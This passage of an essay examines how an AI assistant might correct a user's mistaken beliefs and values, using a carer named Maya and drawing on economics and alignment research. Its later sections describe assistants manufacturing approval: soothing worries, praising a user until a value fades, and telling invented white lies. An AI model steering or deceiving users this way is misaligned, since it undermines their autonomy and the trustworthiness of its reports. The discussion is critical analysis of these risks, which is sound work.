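Economists have had a similar argument about policy. They traditionally judged a policy by how well it satisfied people's preferences, but experiments showed that preferences often shift with seemingly irrelevant details. Many behavioural economists responded by trying to reconstruct what people would prefer if they reasoned without mistakes. In *Nudge* (2008), for instance, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

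Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. If economists correct the shell's faults, the agent's consistent preferences are supposed to appear. The critics doubt that these preferences exist.

Their example is Joe, who takes either cake or fruit at a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. If the reasons showed that fruit was better, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was. But he may know exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, and still find that nothing settles how to weigh pleasure against health. He feels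 drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If we insisted that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner could make one up, but it would hardly be one that Joe had all along.

The designer's standard is easier to see in a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, which Infante and colleagues discuss. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risky treatments contradict one another. The method fits a model of typical human biases to the answers, sets the biases to zero and uses what is left to choose the treatment. The result always agrees with expected utility theory, because the method's designers had already decided this was the right theory of choice.

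Even someone who accepts that theory may not know which preference to correct. Many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from both options, so this pair of preferences violates expected utility theory, but the theory doesn't determine which of the two is the mistake.

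### How the economists replied

The critics accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Maya's mistake about antibiotics is just as clear. The dispute is about how many other mistakes are this clear.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought it could extend to Joe. If Joe cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, we can tell that he really prefers fruit without supposing a second, rational Joe inside him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that Joe may regret the cake when looking at his waistline in the mirror, but he might equally regret the fruit if he were hungry in the cafeteria and had brought too little money for cake. Asking him which situation shows his true self doesn't help, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask. Hausman's conclusion seems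 reasonable if Joe regrets the cake nearly everywhere, including in the cafeteria the next day, but much weaker if he regrets it only in front of the mirror.

In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden describes Sunstein as arguing, in effect, that the errors are so obvious and the stakes so high that economists needn't wait for a definition of error. Acting without a definition may be good enough for a pension scheme with a few well-studied defaults, but it would be a poor rule for an AI that corrects thousands of a person's attitudes, many of which nobody has studied.

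Thoma (2021) defends a version of the approach with rethought foundations. In her reply to Sugden, she suggests that purified preferences are those a person would reach by well-informed reasoning from her present interests, without changing her fundamental interests. This proposal is close to the fact-corrected model. Sugden objects that a person's sense of what matters to her may depend on the moment as much as her choice of snack does, so the reasoning may have no fixed starting point.

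The economist Douglas Bernheim offers the most cautious version. It discards a choice only if the person misunderstood her options and made a conflicting choice when she understood them. For example, Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have picked the red box, which contains apples, if she had looked inside both. If her well-informed choices still conflict, the method does not resolve the ambiguity.

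But even this version requires a judgement about what counts as understanding. In an experiment that Bernheim helped to run, people valued the same investment twice, once from its final payout and once from its compound rate of return. When someone who didn't understand compound interest gave two different values, the researchers treated the one based on the payout as correct. Sugden replies that payout and rate are equally accurate descriptions of the same thing, like two languages. The researchers' choice seems sensible, since people spend dollars and not percentages, but it doesn't follow from the data alone.

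Another way to avoid the inner agent is to define purified preferences as whatever would make a person's attitudes consistent, without claiming that any process inside her produces them. This removes the doubtful psychology but still allows several answers. If Francene prefers the first of three cities to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, she could become consistent by reversing any one of these preferences.

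### The choices hidden in the actual model

A designer who uses Maya's model as it stands still has to make these decisions. Infante and colleagues' examples are a problem for the actual model too, because they show that a person's present preferences can vary with context.

In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug asked for a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers choosing a free snack for the following week were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, even though the snack would arrive at the same time either way. A designer who wants to copy these people's actual values has to decide which question to ask and when to ask it.

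The designer also has to decide what counts as noise. Suppose Maya gives an antibiotic for 49 fevers out of 50 and only lets the patient rest for the other. The assistant could treat the exception as a slip, or as a sign that she sometimes doubts the drug. The usual assumption of noisy rationality favours treating it as a slip, but the designer chose that assumption.

The actual model is not neutral, but its designer usually has less freedom than the designer of a reflective procedure. The designer of the actual model chooses among attitudes that Maya has had, and other people can check whether she had them, whereas the designer of a reflective procedure chooses among versions of Maya who have never existed. The difference is one of degree, and it could disappear for someone whose attitudes change a great deal from day to day.

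### Declaring the standards openly

If designers can't avoid imposing some standards, they could at least state them. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that AI should not aim at people's aggregated preferences, because sincere and widely shared preferences can do serious harm. In a survey it cites, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. An AI that followed local opinion might help people arrange bribes, and so help preserve the corruption that made bribery seem normal.

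One proposal sets minimum standards that no preference can override. The AI's objective is competence, meaning solving the user's actual problem. It must do this accurately, honestly and lawfully, even if breaking those standards would get a better result. Each standard can be tested without relying on people's preferences. Forecasting scores can measure accuracy, and outcomes such as a patient's recovery can measure competence. An auditor can test honesty by comparing the confidence an AI expresses with its internal probabilities. Lawfulness means supporting rules that apply predictably to everyone, which doesn't require every statute to be just.

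The standards can conflict. Patients are more likely to keep taking a treatment if they have too much confidence in it, so an AI optimized only for outcomes would learn to exaggerate. The honesty limit forbids this even when it would help. If a law requires the AI to leave something out, Kazeev and Phan want the AI to omit as little as the law allows and to disclose the omission where it can. If a law requires the AI to say something false, no answer meets every standard, and the developer must obey or leave the market.

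Above the floor, the AI should adapt to people. It can follow local customs of language and diet, and give different advice to people who disagree about a real trade-off, such as growth versus conservation.

An obvious objection is that the floor is itself a product of one culture, the modern West. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they give comes from within a tradition, but reply that the floor differs in structure from other values. Accuracy depends on reality, competence on outcomes, honesty on what the speaker believes and lawfulness on how predictably rules apply, so none of them changes when public opinion does. They say that a view about gender roles, by contrast, can't be checked against anything outside people's opinions.

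This reply shows that the standards are measurable, but not that they should come first. One could also measure how closely an AI's advice follows a particular scripture, and the result wouldn't change with public opinion either. Their better argument is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, competent help and predictable rules. This works well for accuracy and competence but less well for honesty, since their own example of the patient shows that a lie can serve someone's goals. They would forbid that lie even if coherent extrapolated volition approved of it, which puts their own standard above what people would want on reflection.

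Declaring such a standard is better than leaving it unwritten, because it makes the standard easier to dispute. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. But a declared standard can still be arbitrary, and the person it governs may have no power to change it. Kazeev and Phan also admit that how strictly an AI applies the honesty standard is partly a compromise with what users will tolerate.

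For Maya, the floor would settle the facts but leave most of the values open. The assistant would have to use 0.4 as the chance of clearance, and it couldn't comfort her by saying that the antibiotic will work. But the floor wouldn't help it choose a mapping for vital heat, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as a good outcome. That choice decides between rest and the fever reducer, so the designer would still influence her idealized values.

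### Running several procedures

To find out how much that influence matters, the designer can run several defensible procedures on the same decision and see whether the recommended action changes.

Three of the designer's choices for Maya are whether she begins with the textbook or the healer, whether she keeps or loses her dislike of giving antibiotics, and whether she learns about the upset stomach and the later infection. With two options for each choice, there are eight procedures, all of which use the true chances of clearance.

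| First teacher | Dislike of giving antibiotics | Told of side effects | Antibiotic | Fever reducer | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Kept | No | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Textbook | Kept | Yes | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Textbook | Removed | No | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Textbook | Removed | Yes | 2.9 | 3 | 4 |
| Healer | Kept | No | 4.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Healer | Kept | Yes | 3.4 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Healer | Removed | No | 6.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
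| Healer | Removed | Yes | 5.4 | 7 | 6.5 |

If the assistant breaks the one tie by giving no drug, four procedures recommend rest and four recommend the fever reducer. Of the 28 possible pairs of procedures, 16 (57%) disagree. Changing only the first teacher always changes the recommendation, while changing either of the other two settings never does, so the order of learning is the choice the designer needs to justify. None of the eight procedures makes the antibiotic the single best option, so withholding it is safe in this respect.

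The size of the disagreement matters as well as its frequency. If the assistant chooses rest and the healer should have come first, Maya loses 0.5 points. If it chooses the fever reducer and the textbook should have come first, she loses 1 point. These losses can be compared to some extent because all eight procedures assign 10 points to clearing the infection, and the comparison slightly favours rest.

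A real test would cover many decisions and run each procedure more than once. If two runs of the same procedure disagree about 10% of Maya's decisions and two different procedures disagree about 12%, the choice of procedure hardly matters, but it would matter a great deal if the different procedures disagreed about 40%.

The test should also compare recommended actions, because general statements can hide disagreement. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may produce polished reconciliations or safe abstractions where people still disagree about whose interests should give way. All eight procedures might agree that Maya should "balance comfort and recovery" and still recommend different treatments.

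The main weakness is that someone has to decide which procedures are defensible. A designer who included only procedures that start with the textbook would find perfect agreement. Letting people with opposing views, including Maya's doctor and the healer, each nominate a procedure would help. The procedures could also agree because they share a fault, for example if one language model simulated every version of Maya and made the same mistake about her each time. The test is therefore better at exposing a designer's influence than at proving there is none.

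### Whether different deliberations reach the same verdict

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, did something similar with language models. They took the 1,000 disputes that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was to blame and chose among five verdicts. In some debates the models answered at the same time and then read each other's answers. In others they took turns, so later speakers already knew the earlier verdicts. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

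When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the disputes, depending on the pair, and never agreed on 9% to 17%. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

Taking turns made GPT-4.1 much more likely to go along with a verdict already given. When Claude answered first, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously and about 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. Each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose that verdict by an estimated 9.2. The estimate was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude.

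When all three models took turns, they agreed on nearly every dispute, but the order of turns affected their verdicts. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, they found the person asking not at fault in more than 70% of the disputes. This effect disappeared when Claude went second. A designer who looked only at the rate of agreement would have thought the procedure very reliable.

Changing the instructions did not remove the differences. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as much as correctness, the models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible.

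The study ran each experiment only once, so some individual verdicts might have changed on a second run even under the same rules. But with 1,000 disputes, the large overall differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The models are also old and did not reason at length before answering, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. The disputes were chosen for being divisive, which probably makes the procedures look less stable than they would on ordinary questions.

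Response length may be another source of variation, besides debate. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) studied the value preferences that models express in responses of different lengths and reports inconsistencies across uses. An assistant that simulated Maya's reflection might therefore get a different result by writing a longer version.

Researchers have also used several simulations to study when different people's reflective equilibria converge. A person reaches reflective equilibrium by adjusting her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) surveys work on reflective equilibrium, including these simulations. One represents people's views as logical statements and another as simple classifiers, and each has its own measure of how close two views are. The simulations can show which assumptions lead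 to convergence, but not whether those assumptions hold for people like Maya.

The evidence about people is more encouraging. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reviews deliberative mini-publics, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy question on everyone's behalf. Ireland has used them for abortion and same-sex marriage, and France for climate change. They typically reach high rates of agreement, can overcome polarization and are not easily manipulated by how elites frame an issue. The last finding suggests that human deliberation may resist some of a designer's influence. But agreement within one assembly doesn't show that a second would reach the same verdict with different experts, a different agenda or twice as much time. To find out, researchers would have to put the same question to several assemblies that varied in these ways and count how often their recommendations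 differed.

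## Asking the person to accept or reject corrections

If the assistant proposes corrections to Maya's world model and she accepts or rejects each one, a designer has less influence over her values. The main difficulty is that the assistant can also influence what she accepts.

### Trusting someone else's estimates

Maya could judge another model by Demski's proposed standard, which is whether she believes the model tracks what she cares about. In statistical terms, the standard requires her to believe that the AI's estimate of a latent variable is robustly correlated with the variable's true value.

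Translation relies on an abstraction map that anyone with both models can test, whereas the tracking criterion depends on the person's beliefs about the AI. An AI might represent only sleep, appetite and mood, with no variable for depression, and still give estimates of depression that she trusts. Demski worries that a good translation may not exist, and also sees no strong reason for the person being helped to want one, since she wants her depression to lift whether or not the AI's concepts match hers.

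The criterion gives bad results when Maya trusts the wrong source. With the earlier figures, she would want the antibiotic withheld only if she thought the assistant had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Suppose she puts that chance at 0.1. The assistant could suggest that they compare their predictions with the test results of five earlier patients who took antibiotics for a virus. If two of the five recovered, that result is about 43 times more likely if the assistant's figure of 0.4 is right than if her figure of 0.9 is right. She should then raise the assistant's chance of being right from 0.1 to about 0.83, and she would want the drug withheld.

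No test result can settle a disagreement about vital heat in this way, so Maya might keep trusting the healer. An assistant could also meet the criterion by sounding more confident, which might increase her trust without improving its estimates.

### Asking what she would want if she were wrong

Before trying to change Maya's mind, the assistant can ask her, "If antibiotics did nothing to viruses, what would you give him?" She can answer that she would let him rest, even if she still believes that antibiotics work on viruses. Her answer shows that her preference for the antibiotic depends on that belief.

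A series of such questions can show how wrong she would have to be for her choice to change. If p is the chance of clearance with the antibiotic and the chance without it stays at 0.3, the antibiotic is worth 10p − 2 to her and rest is worth 3. She would switch to rest if p fell below 0.5. The assistant therefore only needs to convince her that the drug fails more often than it works, not that the chance is exactly 0.4.

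The assistant should also ask what she would do if antibiotics cured nearly everyone. Asking in both directions makes it harder for her to guess which answer the assistant wants.

Maya's answers are predictions about herself, and they may be wrong. The smoker who believes smoking is harmless might say he would stop if it were dangerous, then keep smoking after learning that it is. Demski's believer in ancestral ghosts has a worse problem, because she wouldn't trust her own reaction to learning that there are none. The assistant might do better to ask Maya whether she would still want her father to sit up and eat if vital heat didn't exist, because she can answer that without rethinking her whole idea of health.

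### Model reconciliation

If the assistant already has a plan, it can look for the corrections that would make the plan sensible to Maya. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of edits to a person's model. The machine finds the smallest set as follows:

1. List the differences between the person's model and the machine's.
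2. Make one edit to the person's model and check whether the machine's plan is now the best one available in it.
3. If no single edit is enough, try larger sets until one works.
4. Tell the person about those edits.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive off and put the block down, so the tucking looks like wasted effort. Adding one condition to the person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, solves the problem.

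The smallest explanation may stop working when the person learns something else. If she finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso, but doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the robot's plan will look wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also search for the smallest explanation that no later correction can undo. In a set of block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanations needed two or three edits and the more durable ones needed three to five. For one problem, finding the smallest explanation took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and almost two hours with ten.

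For Maya, the smallest explanation is to lower the antibiotic's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.4. With vital heat set aside, the antibiotic then scores 2 and rest scores 3 in her model, so letting her father rest makes sense to her. But she still thinks the chance without the drug is 0.3, so she believes the antibiotic helps a little. Rest scores higher only because she dislikes giving antibiotics. If she got over that dislike, she would give one to the next patient with a virus. The assistant should tell her that the chance is 0.4 whatever she does, even though the smaller correction is enough to justify the plan.

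Several explanations may also tie for smallest, so somebody still has to decide which true facts Maya hears. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value explanations differently even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a second paper with the same main title. In a mock search-and-rescue task, 22 people explained a robot's route to a teammate whose map was outdated. Those who only had to show that the route was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the smallest explanation.

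Another 27 people judged the robot's routes and could ask it for an explanation. Those who asked usually judged the route correctly, and most of the 27 strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. Routes that already looked best on the outdated map would have needed no explanation, but their average cost was 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best routes.

The robot's explanations were all true, so the study doesn't show whether people would have noticed a false one. The 2017 method allows only edits that match the machine's own model, and its developers point out that without this rule a machine could deceive people. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells you white lies to get you to eat healthily. Maya's assistant could invent a danger to her father's heart, and any invented harm worth more than 4 points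 to her would make rest look best.

Even a truthful explanation shows only that the plan would make sense to Maya if she accepted the edits. She might have good reason to reject one. For example, her father might also have a bacterial infection, in which case the assistant's model needs correcting.

### Recovering what she expected

Instead of explaining its plan, the assistant could try to work out what Maya expected from an instruction. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) assumes that people give a machine a reward function because they expect it to lead to certain outcomes. The machine should try to bring about those outcomes in the real world, or recognise that it can't.

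Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a supervisor who wants a machine to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches. She has confused the switches, so any reward that leads to safety in her model leads to danger in reality. They use this example to prove that there may be no single reward function that meets her expectations in both her model and reality. The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. If she could reward the safe state itself, one reward function would work in both. An assistant that keeps Maya's overall value of 4 for giving the antibiotic makes the same mistake as the supervisor, because it rewards the action rather than the outcome she wants from it.

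Their algorithm assumes that the machine already knows the person's model. It finds the states that every best plan in her model would reach, which may be her goals, and the states that no best plan would reach, which she may want to avoid. It then looks for a plan in the machine's own model that reaches all the possible goals and avoids all the states she may want to avoid. If there is no such plan, it asks her questions about the states that cause the conflict, such as "Do I need to avoid this?", and tries again.

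The researchers tested the method on five kinds of grid task with up to 144 squares. It needed an average of about 1 to 14 questions, and its plans met every expectation. A simplified comparison method, which planned from a single inferred reward function, violated an average of about one to six expectations. But a program answered the questions from a record of the correct answers, so the tests don't show how well people would answer them.

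If Maya told the assistant to give the antibiotic, this algorithm wouldn't generate any questions for her, because it checks only that each goal is possible and the drug has some chance of leading to recovery. The wider framework can also represent the expectation that the infection will clear with a probability of at least 0.9. No treatment meets that expectation, so the assistant would have to tell her that following her instruction can't achieve what she wants.

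### Reflective dialogue

These procedures assume that Maya has definite expectations or beliefs to recover. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used a language model to help people work out what they thought. A participant saw a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and explained whether each fitted a value such as respect. The language model suggested features she might be using and others she could consider, and she responded and could revise her earlier judgements. The system then asked her about the example whose classification was most uncertain. Finally, a language model used the whole conversation to predict how she would judge new cases.

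In one study, 21 people judged whether an agent was respectful when it picked apples near other agents' orchards. The system predicted their judgments with an average balanced accuracy of 68% with the reflective dialogue and 59% without it. In another study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. The dialogue needed only four to six examples per person, but in the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 examples from each person reached 79%. The system used GPT-3.5, so a current model might well do better.

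The suggestions also changed some people's minds. In interviews about the apple study, five participants said they reconsidered what respect meant after seeing the system's alternatives. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may have been. It could also have raised the system's measured accuracy, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. If a suggestion moved someone towards features the language model could easily recognise, accuracy would rise even if the system had learned nothing about that person's earlier view. Researchers could separate these effects by collecting labels before and after the dialogue and giving different suggestions to different groups.

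### How approval can be manufactured

An assistant rewarded for Maya's approval can earn it by proposing good corrections or by making her easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The AI was trained to maximise her future satisfaction and learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging healthy habits. She ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which would have horrified her earlier self.

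Carroll and colleagues' simplest model is about Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the ratings as he gives them, it gains from converting him when it has at least three steps. If it judges the whole period by Bob's final preferences, one step is enough, because he has already been converted by then. They call this second objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

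The measure of reflective endorsement in *Constructive Alignment* also relies on the person's final preferences, so what happened to Bob would pass if this were the only measure used.

Using his first preferences instead would not always be safer. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep showing them to him even after he had changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he comes to hate and keeps him in it.

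The mathematics doesn't show which influence is bad, because the same numbers could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

The most cautious rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person that could come about would be at least as happy with the result as if the AI had done nothing. Suppose Maya would give her father the antibiotic if the assistant did nothing. Judged by the true outcomes, rest scores 4 points and the antibiotic 2 for Maya both before and after the correction, so the assistant may act. But in the illness where the antibiotic beats rest by 1 point, a Maya who has never thought about resistance would be worse off if the antibiotic were withheld. The assistant therefore may not intervene,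 even if she would later care a great deal about the strangers.

### Whether other constraints prevent steering

Reflective endorsement is one of five constraints in *Constructive Alignment*, so the others might catch an assistant that manufactures approval. Suppose the assistant finds vital heat awkward. It never says anything false, but it praises Maya whenever she leaves vital heat out of a decision. Over 30 days, the value she puts on vital heat falls steadily from 5 to 0. She is glad about the change, so it passes the endorsement test.

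| Other constraint | What it requires | Does it stop the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | No, she has one fewer value to conflict with the rest |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow | No, her beliefs about vital heat don't get worse |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of her preferences, the more it keeps her options open | Probably not, since the praise makes her preferences easier to predict |
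| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far from a baseline | It depends on the baseline and the limit |

Epistemic integrity would at least prohibit the invented danger to her father's heart. Bounded influence is the only constraint that might stop the praise. It sums the daily distance between her preferences with the assistant and her preferences under a baseline policy. If she would have kept valuing vital heat at 5 under the baseline, the distance grows by a sixth of a point each day, and the daily distances sum to 77.5 after 30 days.

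Suppose the assistant had instead explained on the first day that medicine recognises no such thing as vital heat, and Maya had dropped the idea at once. The distance would have been 5 on each of the 30 days, for a total of 150. A limit of 100 would therefore allow the praise and forbid the honest explanation. The separate limit on the distance at any one time can't distinguish the two cases, because both reach 5.

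A different baseline reverses the result. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the baseline for education might be a human tutor. If the baseline is a good doctor who would have given Maya the same explanation on the first day, the honest assistant scores 0 and the one that praises her scores 72.5. The constraint can then catch the steering, but only because the designer has already decided what counts as good influence. The paper leaves the baseline and all the limits open.

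It may help to ask Maya why she changed her mind. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls for models of value that can distinguish a considered change from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. It argues that a ranking of preferences can't do this because it leaves out the person's reasons. If Maya says she dropped vital heat because she had always cared about her father's comfort, her reason connects the change to something she already valued. If she can say only that the assistant seemed pleased, the change is suspect. But people can invent reasons afterwards or repeat ones the assistant gave them.

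A simpler protection is to avoid rewarding the assistant for her approval. Its developers could instead reward it for accurate predictions and for describing the evidence on both sides, and treat her acceptance and rejection as equally good outcomes. Someone else could also ask her the same questions. If her answers depend on who is asking, the assistant shouldn't rely on them.

### What the developers' rules say

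*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic calls the "final authority" on its vision for its AI model Claude, covers some of this. It judges whether someone's reliance on Claude is healthy by whether they would endorse it on reflection. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The assistant that quietly praised Maya would probably fail that last test.

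The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* give more weight to informed wishes. If a request seems to conflict with a user's long-term goals, the model should briefly point this out, then respect the user's decision once she understands the concern. The spec also prohibits the model from steering users towards its own agenda, including by selective emphasis.

Under OpenAI's rule, a model would tell Maya that antibiotics don't work on viruses and then leave the choice to her. This fits the case against paternalism, though the fit is less clear when her father is the one taking the drug. Neither document gives a procedure for working out what a person would endorse on reflection, so a model has to ask or guess.

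### A working rule for each kind of error

The right procedure depends on how much of the correction is a matter of fact and whether Maya will use the mistaken belief again.

| Kind of error | What the assistant should do | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong probability | Correct it silently if the best option stays the same, and otherwise tell her | She is surprised by a result and says she would have wanted to know |
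| False causal link | Correct it and tell her | She agrees, but makes the same prediction about the next patient |
| Variable without a counterpart | Ask what she wants it for | Her judgement of a new case contradicts the replacement |
| Missing variable | Tell her the facts, then ask how much they matter | Her answer changes with the presentation |
| Value she might disown | Ask, and change nothing until she answers | Her values move towards the assistant's suggestions and she can't say why |

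If Maya thinks one patient in ten feels sick after taking a fever reducer and the true figure is one in twelve, she gains little from being told. Reporting every such correction to her probability estimates would make the important ones hard to notice. But if a correction changes which option the assistant recommends, she needs to know about it to judge the advice. The assistant should also keep a list of the corrections it didn't mention, which she can read at any time.

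**Causal links.** Maya will use her belief about antibiotics again when the assistant isn't there, so if the assistant corrects it only in its own calculations, her next patient would still be at risk. Telling her also gives her a chance to object. If she rejects the correction, the assistant can offer to compare predictions, as with the five earlier patients. It shouldn't pretend to agree or secretly replace the drug with something harmless.

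Vital heat has no counterpart in medicine, and no medical fact determines whether Maya should care about energy or warmth once she gives up the idea. The assistant therefore needs to ask her before it can choose between rest and the fever reducer. It should be especially suspicious of a replacement for vital heat that makes its own task easier. If there is no time to ask, rest is the safer choice, since she can still give the fever reducer an hour later.

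**Missing variables.** The assistant can tell Maya how resistance spreads, but she has to decide how much the harm to strangers matters. It should present the facts in more than one way, because a table of figures and a film about one patient might lead her to different answers. If they do, she doesn't yet have a settled value, and the assistant should show her both answers instead of choosing one or averaging them.

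**Values.** The assistant may predict correctly that Maya would disown her dislike of giving antibiotics if she remembered the rude pharmacist. It can remind her of him and ask whether the dislike still matters to her. Until she answers, the −2 should stay in the calculation, because the assistant has only predicted her approval. She should also be able to change her answer later. If she changes it as soon as she talks to someone else, the assistant may have influenced her first answer.
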